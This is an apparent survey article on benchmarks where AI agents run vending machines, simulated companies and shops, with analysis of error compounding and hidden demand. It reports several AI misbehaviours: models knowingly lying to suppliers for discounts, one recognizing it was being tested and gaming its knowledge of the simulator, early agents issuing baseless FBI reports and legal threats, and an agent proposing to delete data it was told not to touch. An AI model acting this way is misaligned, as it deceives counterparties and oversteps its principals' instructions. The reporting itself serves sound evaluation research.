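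In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours. Instead, it searched for a support team that did not exist and then declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived. It accused the supplier of keeping its money and sent increasingly extreme legal threats, eventually giving the supplier one second to respond. After a similar mistake, o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, for about 1,300 messages.

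The error in step 3 could mean that the delivery is late or that something is broken. Each explanation implies a different outcome the next day, so checking the storage again would distinguish them. The failing agents skipped this simple check and interpreted new events to fit what they already believed. For example, once Sonnet believed that the business was closed, it saw an ordinary fee as theft.

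A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that the e-mail announcing a delivery was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales. The agent had access to the evidence it needed for some time before using it.

### Was the context window full?

The harness showed each model only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, plus anything it chose to look up in its notes. *Vending-Bench* gives three reasons to doubt that this memory limit caused the breakdowns.

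Sales did not stop at about the time the context window filled, as they should have if a full window were the trigger. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. When Andon Labs tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, larger windows led to worse results.

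The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with only nine points it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.56 and 0.75. A delay of 51 days also doesn't rule out forgetting, because a full window keeps losing its oldest messages, and the agent may not need a lost fact until weeks later. The individual runs are more convincing, since Sonnet's shortest run went wrong within 18 simulated days, while its window took 51 days to fill on average. The agent also doesn't need a long memory to avoid the delivery mistake, because it has the date and the error message in front of it.

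### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee but runs for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds problems that Andon Labs had encountered with real vending machines. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts.

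Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, according to the research group Epoch AI. The highest score by mid-November 2026 was about a quarter of that. The scores below for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese media report on Andon Labs' posts. The rest come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

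| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

These models no longer break down as those of early 2025 did. According to Andon Labs, the best ones keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers. The score therefore now depends heavily on purchasing, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent lost track of events. The balance also excludes the cost of running the model, which for the year is $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces the gap between their balances from about $1,100 to $400.

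Suspicion was part of what held Claude Fable 5.2 back. 新智元 reports that the model recognized the test and remembered from the original paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs says that the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the result. Knowing how the simulated market worked evidently did not make up for buying badly. The result may also not show how the model would run a real shop, where it would have less reason to suspect a trap.

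Another problem is that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged it about a fifth less than it had really paid. It knew the true prices and expected the false ones to win it a discount, so better knowledge would not have stopped it. The instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance counts, whereas a real owner would also care about the shop's reputation and legal risks.

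### Andon Labs' real businesses

Andon Labs also puts agents in charge of real machines and shops. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that the agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses alone. None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One agent sold credits at its reduced happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from customers on terrible terms. A later agent, Mona, brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, but sales alone do not show whether its shop was profitable.

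In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent and run their own real businesses. In early December 2026, the project's page listed 15 of them, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes. Ten had made no sales, and the other five had made 12 between them. All 15 were losing money, $2,742 in total. Many new businesses lose money at first, and the page has no human businesses for comparison. Still, a good balance in a simulated year does not yet mean that a model can find real customers.

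### How small errors compound

A common explanation for failures over long horizons is that small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, the chance that it gets 100 steps right in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For 365 steps, the chance is under 3%. To have an even chance of completing 3,000 messages without a mistake, an agent would have to average no more than about one error in 4,300 messages.

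Agents that finish a year of Vending-Bench 2 with thousands of dollars surely make more mistakes than that. The calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal, that it is never caught, and that mistakes are independent, and each of these assumptions can be wrong.

Checking reduces the number of errors an agent acts on. If the agent catches 90% of its errors beforehand, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of getting through 100 steps without acting on an error rises from 37% to 90%. The required price checks in Project Vend worked this way.

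Recovery matters even more over a long period. Suppose an agent on track goes wrong with probability e each day, and an agent that has gone wrong recovers with probability r each day. In the long run, the agent is on track r / (e + r) of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, it takes five days on average to recover and is on track 95% of the time, however long the task lasts. If r falls to 0.001, the share falls to 9%, even though e has not changed. The breakdowns in *Vending-Bench* resemble the second case. Believing a few hours too soon that a delivery has arrived is a small mistake, but an agent that stops checking its storage has almost no chance of recovering.

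Mistakes also tend to share a cause. Suppose one run in five starts with a misunderstanding that ruins it, and the other four never go wrong. Then 80% of runs succeed whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. Some results in *Vending-Bench* roughly fit this pattern. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one very successful run, while its other four failed within days without a sale.

A check can also fail for the same reason the mistake was made. A manager running on the same model as the shopkeeper is likely to miss the same mistakes, as Seymour Cash often did. Counting the goods in storage is a better check because the result does not depend on what the agent believes. Even a perfect check cannot undo some mistakes, such as spending the shop's last cash on cubes that nobody will buy for what the shop paid.

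### Losing track before acting wrongly

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested whether agents lose track of their surroundings before they act wrongly. Song and Cai built three simulators that record the true state at every step, and compared this record with the agent's own written version of the state. In one simulator, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. Song and Cai varied the number of things the agent had to track (state size) and the number of conditions that had to hold before each sub-goal (state dependency).

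On this task, with up to 40 steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at a state size of 5, in only some at 10, and in none at 20 or above. In a finer scan of state sizes, its limit was about 14. The limits were about 10 for Llama-3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini.

In 78% of the failed runs near the limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost track of the state before its first invalid action, and in the other 22% it did so at the same step. Losing track here means that average agreement between the agent's version of the state and the true state over recent steps fell below half. Agreement was 84% three steps before the first invalid action and 39% when it happened. Results were similar for all three simulators and both models tested. The models typically lost track two steps before the first invalid action, which is enough time for a harness to intervene if it can check the state.

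A modest, smooth loss of accuracy per step can cause a sudden drop in success. If a task needs 40 correct steps, success falls from 67% to 13% to 1.5% as accuracy per step falls from 99% to 95% to 90%. This is a counterexample to Song and Cai's argument that a gradual build-up of errors would cause a gradual decline. They compare the sudden drop to water reaching its boiling point, but they chose the object-moving task for their main experiments partly because a pilot had shown a steep drop on it.

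Their claim that stronger models reach the limit later is also doubtful, since GPT-4o mini outlasted the larger GPT-4o. The order of events is better supported, but the agent's design makes that order more likely, because a planner chooses each action based on the agent's own record of the state. A stronger test of cause would be to correct that record partway through a run and see whether the agent's actions improve.

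In a follow-up in *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2026) extend the work to retrieval, tool use and other tasks. Longer horizons allowed larger chains of errors, but the task and the model's ability limited their size. Increasing the pressure of a task from outside made collapse much more likely, while pressure that arose naturally during a run only modestly predicted later failure.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied more familiar computer tasks with a benchmark called HORIZON. They define a task's horizon as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so repeating a failed click 50 times does not lengthen the horizon. Buying headphones for under $200, for example, has a horizon of eight actions. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating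 systems, databases and a simulated robot.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did fairly well on the shortest tasks, but their performance fell sharply as tasks got longer. The drop came earlier in website and robot tasks than in database and operating system tasks, so the number of steps alone does not determine where an agent fails. Longer tasks also had more parts to coordinate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

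Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types, after checking its sorting against a human's on 40 runs. Errors during a run, such as bad plans, misread instructions and unnoticed changes in the surroundings, accounted for 72.5% of the failures. The rest came from false assumptions, limited memory and forgetting. Some failures closely resemble the delivery mistake. In one, the agent misses a command's error message and carries on as if the command had worked. In another, an early database table wrongly includes deleted records, which inflates the results of every later analysis that uses it.

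Wang and colleagues use "forgetting" to mean that an agent fails to apply information that is still in its context window. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch a company's payments data. The agent later proposes deleting an index from the payments tables, even though the instruction is still in its context.

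## Simulated companies and the rules that beat agents

In a company, each decision changes how well the others work. An advertising campaign is worth little if the servers can't handle the new customers, and extra servers are a waste of money if the campaign fails. Running a vending machine involves few such connections, but they are common in the simulated companies that agents run in several benchmarks published since late 2025. In some of these benchmarks, a hand-written program earns more than every language model.

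### A software company for 500 days

In CEO-Bench, the agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. It starts with no customers and $1 million in cash. Its score is the cash it holds after 500 days, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero. The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools and query a 19-table business database. It can change prices and usage limits, buy advertising and server capacity, fund research, negotiate with large customers and post on social media. Chen and colleagues do not limit how many actions it can take in each simulated week. When a new week starts, the harness deletes the history of its actions, so the agent keeps only its instructions and a memory file that it edits.

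The simulator has 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a hidden minimum quality for each price and subscribes if a plan exceeds it. Customers reconsider when their monthly bill is due. The quality they experience depends on development, research and support, but it falls when usage exceeds server capacity. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

The expected number of new prospects a day in each group is, in simplified form,

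reputation × room left in the market × outside conditions × (advertising + referrals).

Because these factors multiply, their effects are hard to separate. Suppose a price cut in week 5 attracts so many users that the servers overload. Quality falls at once, but customers cancel only when their next bills arrive, and the company's reputation also suffers in related groups. If reputation falls by 30%, the company needs 43% more advertising and referrals to attract as many prospects as before. An agent that notices the shortage of prospects in week 10 might blame its advertising, even though the price cut caused it.

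Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, at the highest reasoning effort available. Twenty-five of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than their starting $1 million.

| | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
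| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

The three successful models followed different strategies. Claude Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers to the end. Claude Opus 4.8 built a larger base early but had no customers left by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Losing their customers does not lower their scores, because only cash counts. For a real owner, cash on day 500 would be a proxy for the company's value, since a software company with $11 million and no customers is worth less than one with the same cash and a steady income.

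Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion. They add up what all 26 groups would pay at the highest prices they would accept, subtract the costs, and cut the result by about half to allow for delays and other frictions. But the calculation ignores the need to stay solvent, since the $40,000 a day it assumes for general development would alone use up the starting cash in 25 days. The estimate suggests a lot of room for improvement, but it is too optimistic to be useful for measuring regret.

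### What the better runs had in common

To see what went with success, Chen and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with weaker models on several measures.

One measure was whether the agent found the best advertising channel for each customer group. The simulator hides how well each channel works, so the agent has to infer it from records of past sales. Spending at random would put 20% of the money on the best channel. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put more than that on it, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put less.

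The two stronger models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead with much smaller errors during the first month. They spent a larger share of their development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors copy more slowly than general improvements. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% this way and Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51%, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20.

The advertising result is the most direct evidence about causal knowledge, because choosing the right channel depends on knowing the effect of spending. But all three weaker models in that comparison went bankrupt in every run, and they probably differ from the two stronger ones in many other ways. Percentage errors grow as the actual balance shrinks, which exaggerates the forecasting errors of nearly bankrupt agents. Chen and colleagues counted how often agents wrote "if" in their notes, as a sign of planning for different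 outcomes. The better models used it more, but that could reflect writing style as much as planning.

### Is the long horizon to blame?

The length of the task cannot be the only reason agents fail. To test whether agents go bankrupt on, say, day 300 because they lose track of events, Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximize cash over that period. Every model they evaluated still finished with less than it started with.

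But a shorter horizon also leaves less time for investments to pay off. Claude Fable 5's best full-length run had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million, and the fixed rule does not start advertising until day 20. Over 50 days, the best policy may be to spend almost nothing. An agent given the deadline should account for this, so losing money is still a mistake, though perhaps a different one from those that cause bankruptcy later. Running the fixed rule and a do-nothing policy for the same 50 days would show how much profit was possible.

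Competition seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from the full simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better over the same 500 days.

*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) varies both the length of the task and the need to plan ahead. The agent builds an amusement park on a 20 × 20 grid and takes one action each morning. In easy mode, it has 50 days and can build anything it can afford. In medium mode, it has 100 days but must pay for research to unlock better rides, shops and staff. Human players built more valuable parks in medium mode because they had more time, while the models generally built less valuable ones. GPT-5, the best model, scored 8.8% of the human result in easy mode and 4.4% in medium mode.

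One common mistake was to research an improved roller coaster and never build it. Models other than GPT-5 did this in 13 of the 14 runs in which they researched it, typically because the coaster was too expensive. To avoid this, an agent needs the ability to predict its future cash before it pays for the research, rather than a better memory.

The human scores come from an online leaderboard where players could share strategies and retry the same parks as often as they liked. They show how well people can play after practice, not how well they would do on a first attempt with only the manual, which is how the models played.

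In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a longer horizon changes how models rank. The agent manages a football club for 20 simulated years, trading players, negotiating contracts and investing in facilities. It makes decisions at 340 to 400 points, each in a new conversation, and uses a notebook to carry its plans forward. On one of the three random seeds, the ranking of models after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th of 15.

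Cutting back on slow investments near the end was the behaviour most closely associated with a high score. Claude Fable 5, the overall winner, reduced its investments in facilities and the youth academy from 2.4 a season to 0.8 in the last four years. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19. Across the 15 models, investing late was associated with a lower final score (correlation −0.58). Keeping less cash idle and renewing contracts early also went with higher scores, but those correlations were weak enough to be due to chance. Using more tokens made no clear difference.

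### Facts that agents could have inferred

Some of these benchmarks hide an important fact that agents can work out from their own records. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a year to run a startup with eight employees and $200,000. The startup earns money by accepting jobs from six clients, about a third of whom are dishonest. After the agent accepts a dishonest client's job, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount, so the deadline is almost impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35% of the advertised fee. Dishonest clients offer good fees, so the agent can't identify them by price, but it can look up its past successes and failures with each client.

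A few failures are enough to identify a dishonest client. Suppose 35% of clients are dishonest, their jobs fail 95% of the time, and honest clients' jobs fail 20% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the client is dishonest is

0.35 × 0.95 / (0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.20) ≈ 0.72.

After two failures, the probability that a client is dishonest is 0.92. The best agents had even clearer evidence, because they noticed that the work increased after they accepted a job. But in two thirds of all runs, the agent's notes contained nothing about avoiding any client. Half of the 12 models accepted dishonest clients' jobs more often than random choice would have. He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to the failure to avoid these clients. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million over three seeds, while seven models finished below $200,000 on average.

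*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides the quality of suppliers instead. The agent runs a supermarket for 180 days, starting with 30,000 in cash and paying 600 a day in rent. Each of the 96 products has five possible suppliers. The agent can see their prices, but it must infer quality from returns and reviews. Across all runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the highest-quality one 21.5% of the time, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random. The highest-quality supplier is not always the most profitable, but low quality leads to returns and bad reviews, which reduce later sales.

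Only two of the seven models kept the supermarket open for all 180 days. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351, the highest of any model but still less than it started with. DeepSeek V4 Pro sold about 20% more units but finished with less than half the net worth, so units sold were a poor guide to success. Lack of information does not explain GPT-5.5's result, because before 97% of its orders and price changes it had looked up every kind of information that Zhang and colleagues considered necessary. Its prices were still on average 18% away from their estimate of the most profitable price.

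In FM-Bench, agents cannot see the lowest price that another club will accept for a player. Each rejected bid raises that price, so an agent that starts low and gradually bids higher makes the player more expensive. The median model made 30 offers per player signed, while Claude Fable 5 made 9 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 73. Wang and colleagues compare this with an oracle that reads the hidden price and needs only one offer. An agent without that information could not match the oracle, but it could start higher if it understood that its rejected bids raise the price.

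MAPs tests more directly whether agents can learn how their world works by experimenting. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave models 100 days in a practice mode where they could undo actions, add money and switch between parks. The models wrote notes for later use. Practice usually did not help or made scores worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 2.3% of the human score to 0.4% in easy mode. GPT-5 improved from 4.4% to 6.5% in medium mode, but its results varied so much between runs that the gain could be luck.

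Many of the notes repeated the manual or described only one situation. Others attributed a change to the agent's latest action when the park's overall design had caused it. But accurate predictions helped when the researchers supplied them. GPT-5 Nano's score in medium mode rose from 0.4% to 1.6% when it could try out plans four steps ahead in a copy of the real simulator.

Agents can also make basic commercial mistakes even when they have enough information. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of an export business for 30 simulated days, with $80,000 and more than 60 tools. They estimated the hidden demand from public information, and their estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking of opportunities. But 51% of the 150 runs lost money. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 recognized that shipping and tariff costs differed between countries but charged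 the same price everywhere, and it sold 98 of its 142 orders below cost. The model also averaged $51,750 in fines for trading without permits.

Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of pricing by changing only the prices in a scripted strategy. With prices that covered all costs and responded to sales, the script finished with $144,069. An extreme markup brought in only 48 orders but left it with $93,806. Prices close to the purchase cost brought in 573 orders but left it with only $35,697, so an agent judged by its number of orders would have preferred the worst of the three strategies.

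### What a fixed rule's win shows

The hand-written programs in these benchmarks differ greatly in what they know, so beating one can mean very different things.

| Benchmark | Best model | Program | What the program can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | $12.6 million (best of 3 runs) | $15.8 million | The best advertising channels, which agents must infer |
| Business Arena | $188,488 (mean of 10) | $436,195 | Only what agents can see |
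| FM-Bench, simple rule | 90.9 points (mean of 3) | 17.1 points | Only what agents can see |
| FM-Bench, oracle | 90.9 points (mean of 3) | 95.5 points | The full hidden state |
| RetailBench, oracle | 24,351 (best run) | 131,510 | Hidden simulator data |

Under CEO-Bench's rule, the company sells three plans at fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55. It spends $6,000 a day on development for a single customer group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to that group. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000, and it adjusts server capacity to recent usage. It never does market research or reads social media.

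This rule has its designers' knowledge of the business built in, so it doesn't have to discover anything. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed that the agents faced, and reported the best. That amounts to 24 attempts at the same company history, while an agent had to learn during a single run. The agents work in Python and could have written a similar program, but they had no simulator in which to search for good settings.

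The rule finished with only 25% more than Claude Fable 5's best run. Given the rule's advantages, this is weak evidence that simple rules are better than the strongest agents. The result reflects worse on the 13 models that never made a profit. They lost money in a market where steady spending on one customer group turned $1 million into nearly $16 million. Most of them would have done better with any profitable version of this policy, even without the best settings.

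Business Arena provides stronger evidence, because its best program uses only information that agents can also see. The program earned more than twice as much as the best model did on average, which shows that the available information was enough to do much better. But the program is complex. It estimates demand and profit for every combination of product and country, updates those estimates after each day's sales, and uses them to coordinate purchases, prices and advertising. Pan and colleagues also selected it from several strategies written by people who knew how the market worked, so its success does not show that a newcomer could have found the strategy in 30 days.

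FM-Bench is the counterexample, since all 15 models beat its simple rule, most by a wide margin. This may be partly because its market reacts to what each club does. For example, repeated dealings with the same club raise prices, so a strategy can become less effective the more an agent uses it. When Wang and colleagues put the rule in a league with the 15 models, it was out of the game by the third year. However, a better rule might have done well.

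An agent can also score close to an oracle while getting much worse results. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% as many points as FM-Bench's oracle, but the scoring formula uses logarithms, which shrink large differences in results. If the whole gap of 4.6 points came from growth in the club's value, the oracle's club would have gained almost 60% more value than the agent's.

Some of the oracle's lead in RetailBench may come from thoroughness rather than hidden data. The oracle manages 38 products a day, whereas the models dealt with fewer than 8. A script can check every product with very little computation, and a language model could write such a script. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two effects by running the same policy without access to the hidden data.

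Comparisons with people depend just as much on how practised the people are. Six people played FM-Bench for the first time, and four lost their jobs so often that their runs ended early. The best of the six scored 74.6, lower than 12 of the 15 models. In MAPs, the human players could practise without limit, and they scored more than ten times as high as the best model.

### Luck, harnesses and newer models

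Reporting the best of three runs makes unreliable agents look good. GPT-5.6 Sol's best CEO-Bench run finished with $11.3 million, but its other two went bankrupt after about 190 days. If those two count as zero, its average is $3.8 million. An agent that succeeds in a quarter of its runs has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

Business Arena gives some idea of how many runs a fair comparison needs. Lasting differences between models account for about 63% of the variation between single runs, and chance events and choices within a run account for the rest. Pan and colleagues estimate that this share rises to 94% when results are averaged over ten runs, and the same formula gives about 83% for three. All ten runs used the same simulated market, however, so they don't show which model would do best in a different one. CEO-Bench has the same limitation because it used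 one random seed throughout.

The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two harnesses designed for programming. Both models took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less than they did in the researchers' own minimal harness. In YC-Bench, keeping 30 recent turns in the conversation instead of 20 increased GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds by 123%, but GPT-5.4 did worse with the longer history. All four models that He and colleagues tested got worse once the history grew beyond a certain length.

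These results also describe models that newer versions have replaced. MAPs tested models from 2025, and the strongest models in CEO-Bench were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra finished with more than two and a half times as much money as Claude Fable 5. A much smaller improvement would beat CEO-Bench's fixed rule. Business Arena's best program would be harder to beat, because a model would have to earn 2.3 times as much as the best model tested.

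## Consequences that arrive late or leave no record

In YC-Bench, the company's records included the failures caused by dishonest clients, so an agent could identify those clients by checking the records. Other losses are harder to detect. The log can only record sales of stock the agent ordered, so it doesn't show what else customers would have bought. A customer the agent serves badly may also not leave until weeks later.

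### Demand that the sales log misses

Suppose customers want 10 bottles of milk a day, but the agent stocks only 6. The log shows sales of 6, because recorded sales are the smaller of demand and stock:

sales = min(demand, stock).

Statisticians call demand censored when the data show only that it reached some limit. If a shop stocks 6 bottles a day and customers want 10, an agent that forecasts from the sales log will predict sales of 6, order 6 and sell 6. Its forecast is right every day, but the shop loses 4 sales a day. The agent needs to know how many bottles would sell if the shop stocked 12, and the log only covers days when it stocked 6.

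This gets worse if the agent tries to avoid waste by ordering 10% less than it last sold. It stocks 5.4 bottles on average, sells them all, and then stocks 4.86. After n orders it stocks 6 × 0.9ⁿ bottles, which is about 2 after ten orders. Customers still want 10, but the log records no waste, so the policy seems to be working.

Stock can also shrink without a deliberate cut. Suppose demand is 8, 10 or 12 bottles with equal probability, and the agent always stocks its average recorded sales. If it starts with 10, it sells 8, 10 or 10, an average of 9.3. If it then stocks 9.3, average sales fall to 8.9. Repeating this lowers the average to 8.6 and eventually to 8, the lowest possible demand.

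Operations researchers call this the spiral-down effect. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses it for airlines, which hold back some seats for customers who pay high fares. If an airline makes wrong assumptions about customer behaviour, its high-fare sales, the number of seats it holds back and its revenue can all keep falling.

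In *Censored Data Forecasting*, Pedregal and Trapero (2024) simulated a year of daily restocking with a target of meeting all demand on 80% of days. They compared a standard forecast, which treated sales as demand, with two that accounted for stockouts (times when the shelf was empty).

| Forecast based on | Days with all demand met | Lost sales | Excess stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily sales | 50.9% | 3,522 | 1,596 |
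| Daily sales, corrected for stockouts | 75.1% | 639 | 2,914 |
| Hourly sales, corrected for stockouts | 72.8% | 393 | 2,322 |

With a target of 99%, even the standard forecast achieved 97.4%, because little demand goes unrecorded when a shelf is rarely empty. Pedregal and Trapero call the spiral in their simulation unrealistic, since any human manager would overrule such a forecast. An agent that runs a shop alone needs the common sense to overrule it without a manager's help.

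### How a buyer can recover hidden demand

If the records show how long the shelf was empty, the agent can scale up the sales:

estimated demand = sales × opening hours / hours in stock.

Suppose the shop with 6 bottles is open for ten hours and sells out after six hours. Scaling its sales up to the full day gives an estimate of 6 × 10/6 = 10 bottles, which is correct. In an example Bansal and colleagues give from SMB Bench, their simulated produce wholesaler, a product sells 9,000 grams on a day when its shelf is empty for 8 of 16 hours, so demand was probably about 18,000 grams.

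The formula assumes that customers arrive at a steady rate. If 60% of them come in the first half of the day and 9,000 grams are sold by midday, the full day's demand is 15,000 grams, which the formula overestimates by a fifth. The formula also can't estimate demand when the shelf was empty all day. In both cases, the agent can make a better estimate by using the hourly pattern from days when the product stayed in stock.

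*FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the dataset Bansal and colleagues used to model walk-in demand, contains hourly records from 898 fresh-food stores in 18 Chinese cities. Under 2% of products were out of stock after the morning delivery, but 26% were by 8 p.m. Treating sales as demand underestimated demand by 7.37%, and filling in the missing demand for out-of-stock hours almost eliminated this error. Deeper discounts also led to more stockouts, so a sales log may understate demand most when a promotion works well.

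Better statistics can't fully replace a larger order. If the agent has never stocked more than 6 bottles and knows only that it sold out, it can't tell a demand of 7 from a demand of 70. In *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) calculated how much a few larger orders help. Their buyer has 50 past sales figures and knows on which days the shelf ran empty, but not at what time. They measured the buyer's regret under the least favourable pattern of demand.

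When a limit on stock hid high demand in all 50 observations, a standard statistical correction still left substantial regret, and more observations of the same kind barely reduced it. Replacing one of the 50 observations with one from an order large enough to reveal the full demand cut the regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. Each large order is a small experiment that risks leaving extra stock, which might spoil.

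### Why late effects are hard to attribute

Suppose a restaurant orders 10 kg of tomatoes a day from an agent at $4 a kilogram. The agent pays $2.50 a kilogram wholesale but always ends up 1 kg short. It can buy the missing kilogram at a local market for $6.35 and lose $2.35 on it, or deliver only 9 kg and pay 20 cents in compensation. The short delivery saves $2.15 a day, and the saving appears in the accounts at once.

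These prices are invented, but the premium and the compensation follow the rules of SMB Bench. In some of its quarters, a seller whose deliveries are 10% short for three weeks loses two thirds of the customer's orders. This restaurant would then order 6.7 kg less a day, and the seller would lose $10 in daily profit. Over a 90-day quarter, buying the missing tomatoes every day would cost the seller about $190 more than leaving the orders short, while the lost orders would cost about $690 over the last 69 days.

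An agent that reviews each decision after a week would see only the savings. When orders eventually fall, it may blame whatever changed most recently, such as a price rise or the weather. To find the real cause, it has to look at deliveries from weeks earlier and compare this restaurant with customers who received everything they ordered.

Even that comparison can mislead if the customers differ in other ways. Anderson, Fitzsimons and Simester (2006), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts*, followed 22,921 customers of a bedding catalogue for 13 months. People who order many items are more likely to find one out of stock, and they are also the catalogue's best customers, so a simple comparison could suggest that stockouts increase later demand. After allowing for each customer's past purchases, Anderson and colleagues found that demand was about 22% lower among customers whose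 whole order had been out of stock than among those who had no stockouts.

They also tested what staff should tell customers about a missing item. Offering 10% off to customers willing to wait saved more sales than simply saying the item was out of stock (66% against 60%). But over the following 13 months, stockouts reduced demand most among customers who received this offer. A manager who judged the discount by the sales it saved that week would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

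The catalogue company had never measured what stockouts cost it. Anderson and colleagues observe that managers easily notice unsold stock, because they have to clear it at a discount, while the cost of a stockout stays largely hidden. As a result, managers tend to give too much weight to avoiding unsold stock, and the same caution starts the spiral in the milk example.

A loss of two thirds is large compared with the 22% in the catalogue study. *Multiyear Impact of Backorder Delays* reports only a 2.2% fall in a customer's orders in the year after a delayed item. But business customers may react more strongly. In a project at the clothing maker Hugo Boss, described in Chicago Booth's *How to Sell More Underwear*, retailers increased their orders by more than 10% for each percentage point of improvement in deliveries. In an informal survey of 141 managers at another company, 56% did not expect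 better service to increase demand.

People also learn poorly from late results. In simulations in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009), decision-makers who misjudged the length of a delay learned much more slowly and sometimes settled on a worse choice. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2023) found that longer delays led both ordinary participants and experienced managers to prefer strategies with quick returns. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, so they did worse than the ordinary participants when those beliefs were wrong.

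### Paired businesses in SMB Bench

Bansal and colleagues released SMB Bench in November 2026 to test how agents deal with both problems. The agent buys 18 to 20 perishable products for a wholesaler that serves walk-in shoppers and six restaurants and caterers. The records show how many hours each product was out of stock, so the agent can correct for hidden demand. It can also switch on protection for any of the six business customers. Whenever a protected customer's order would be short, the simulator buys the missing produce from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, if there is enough cash.

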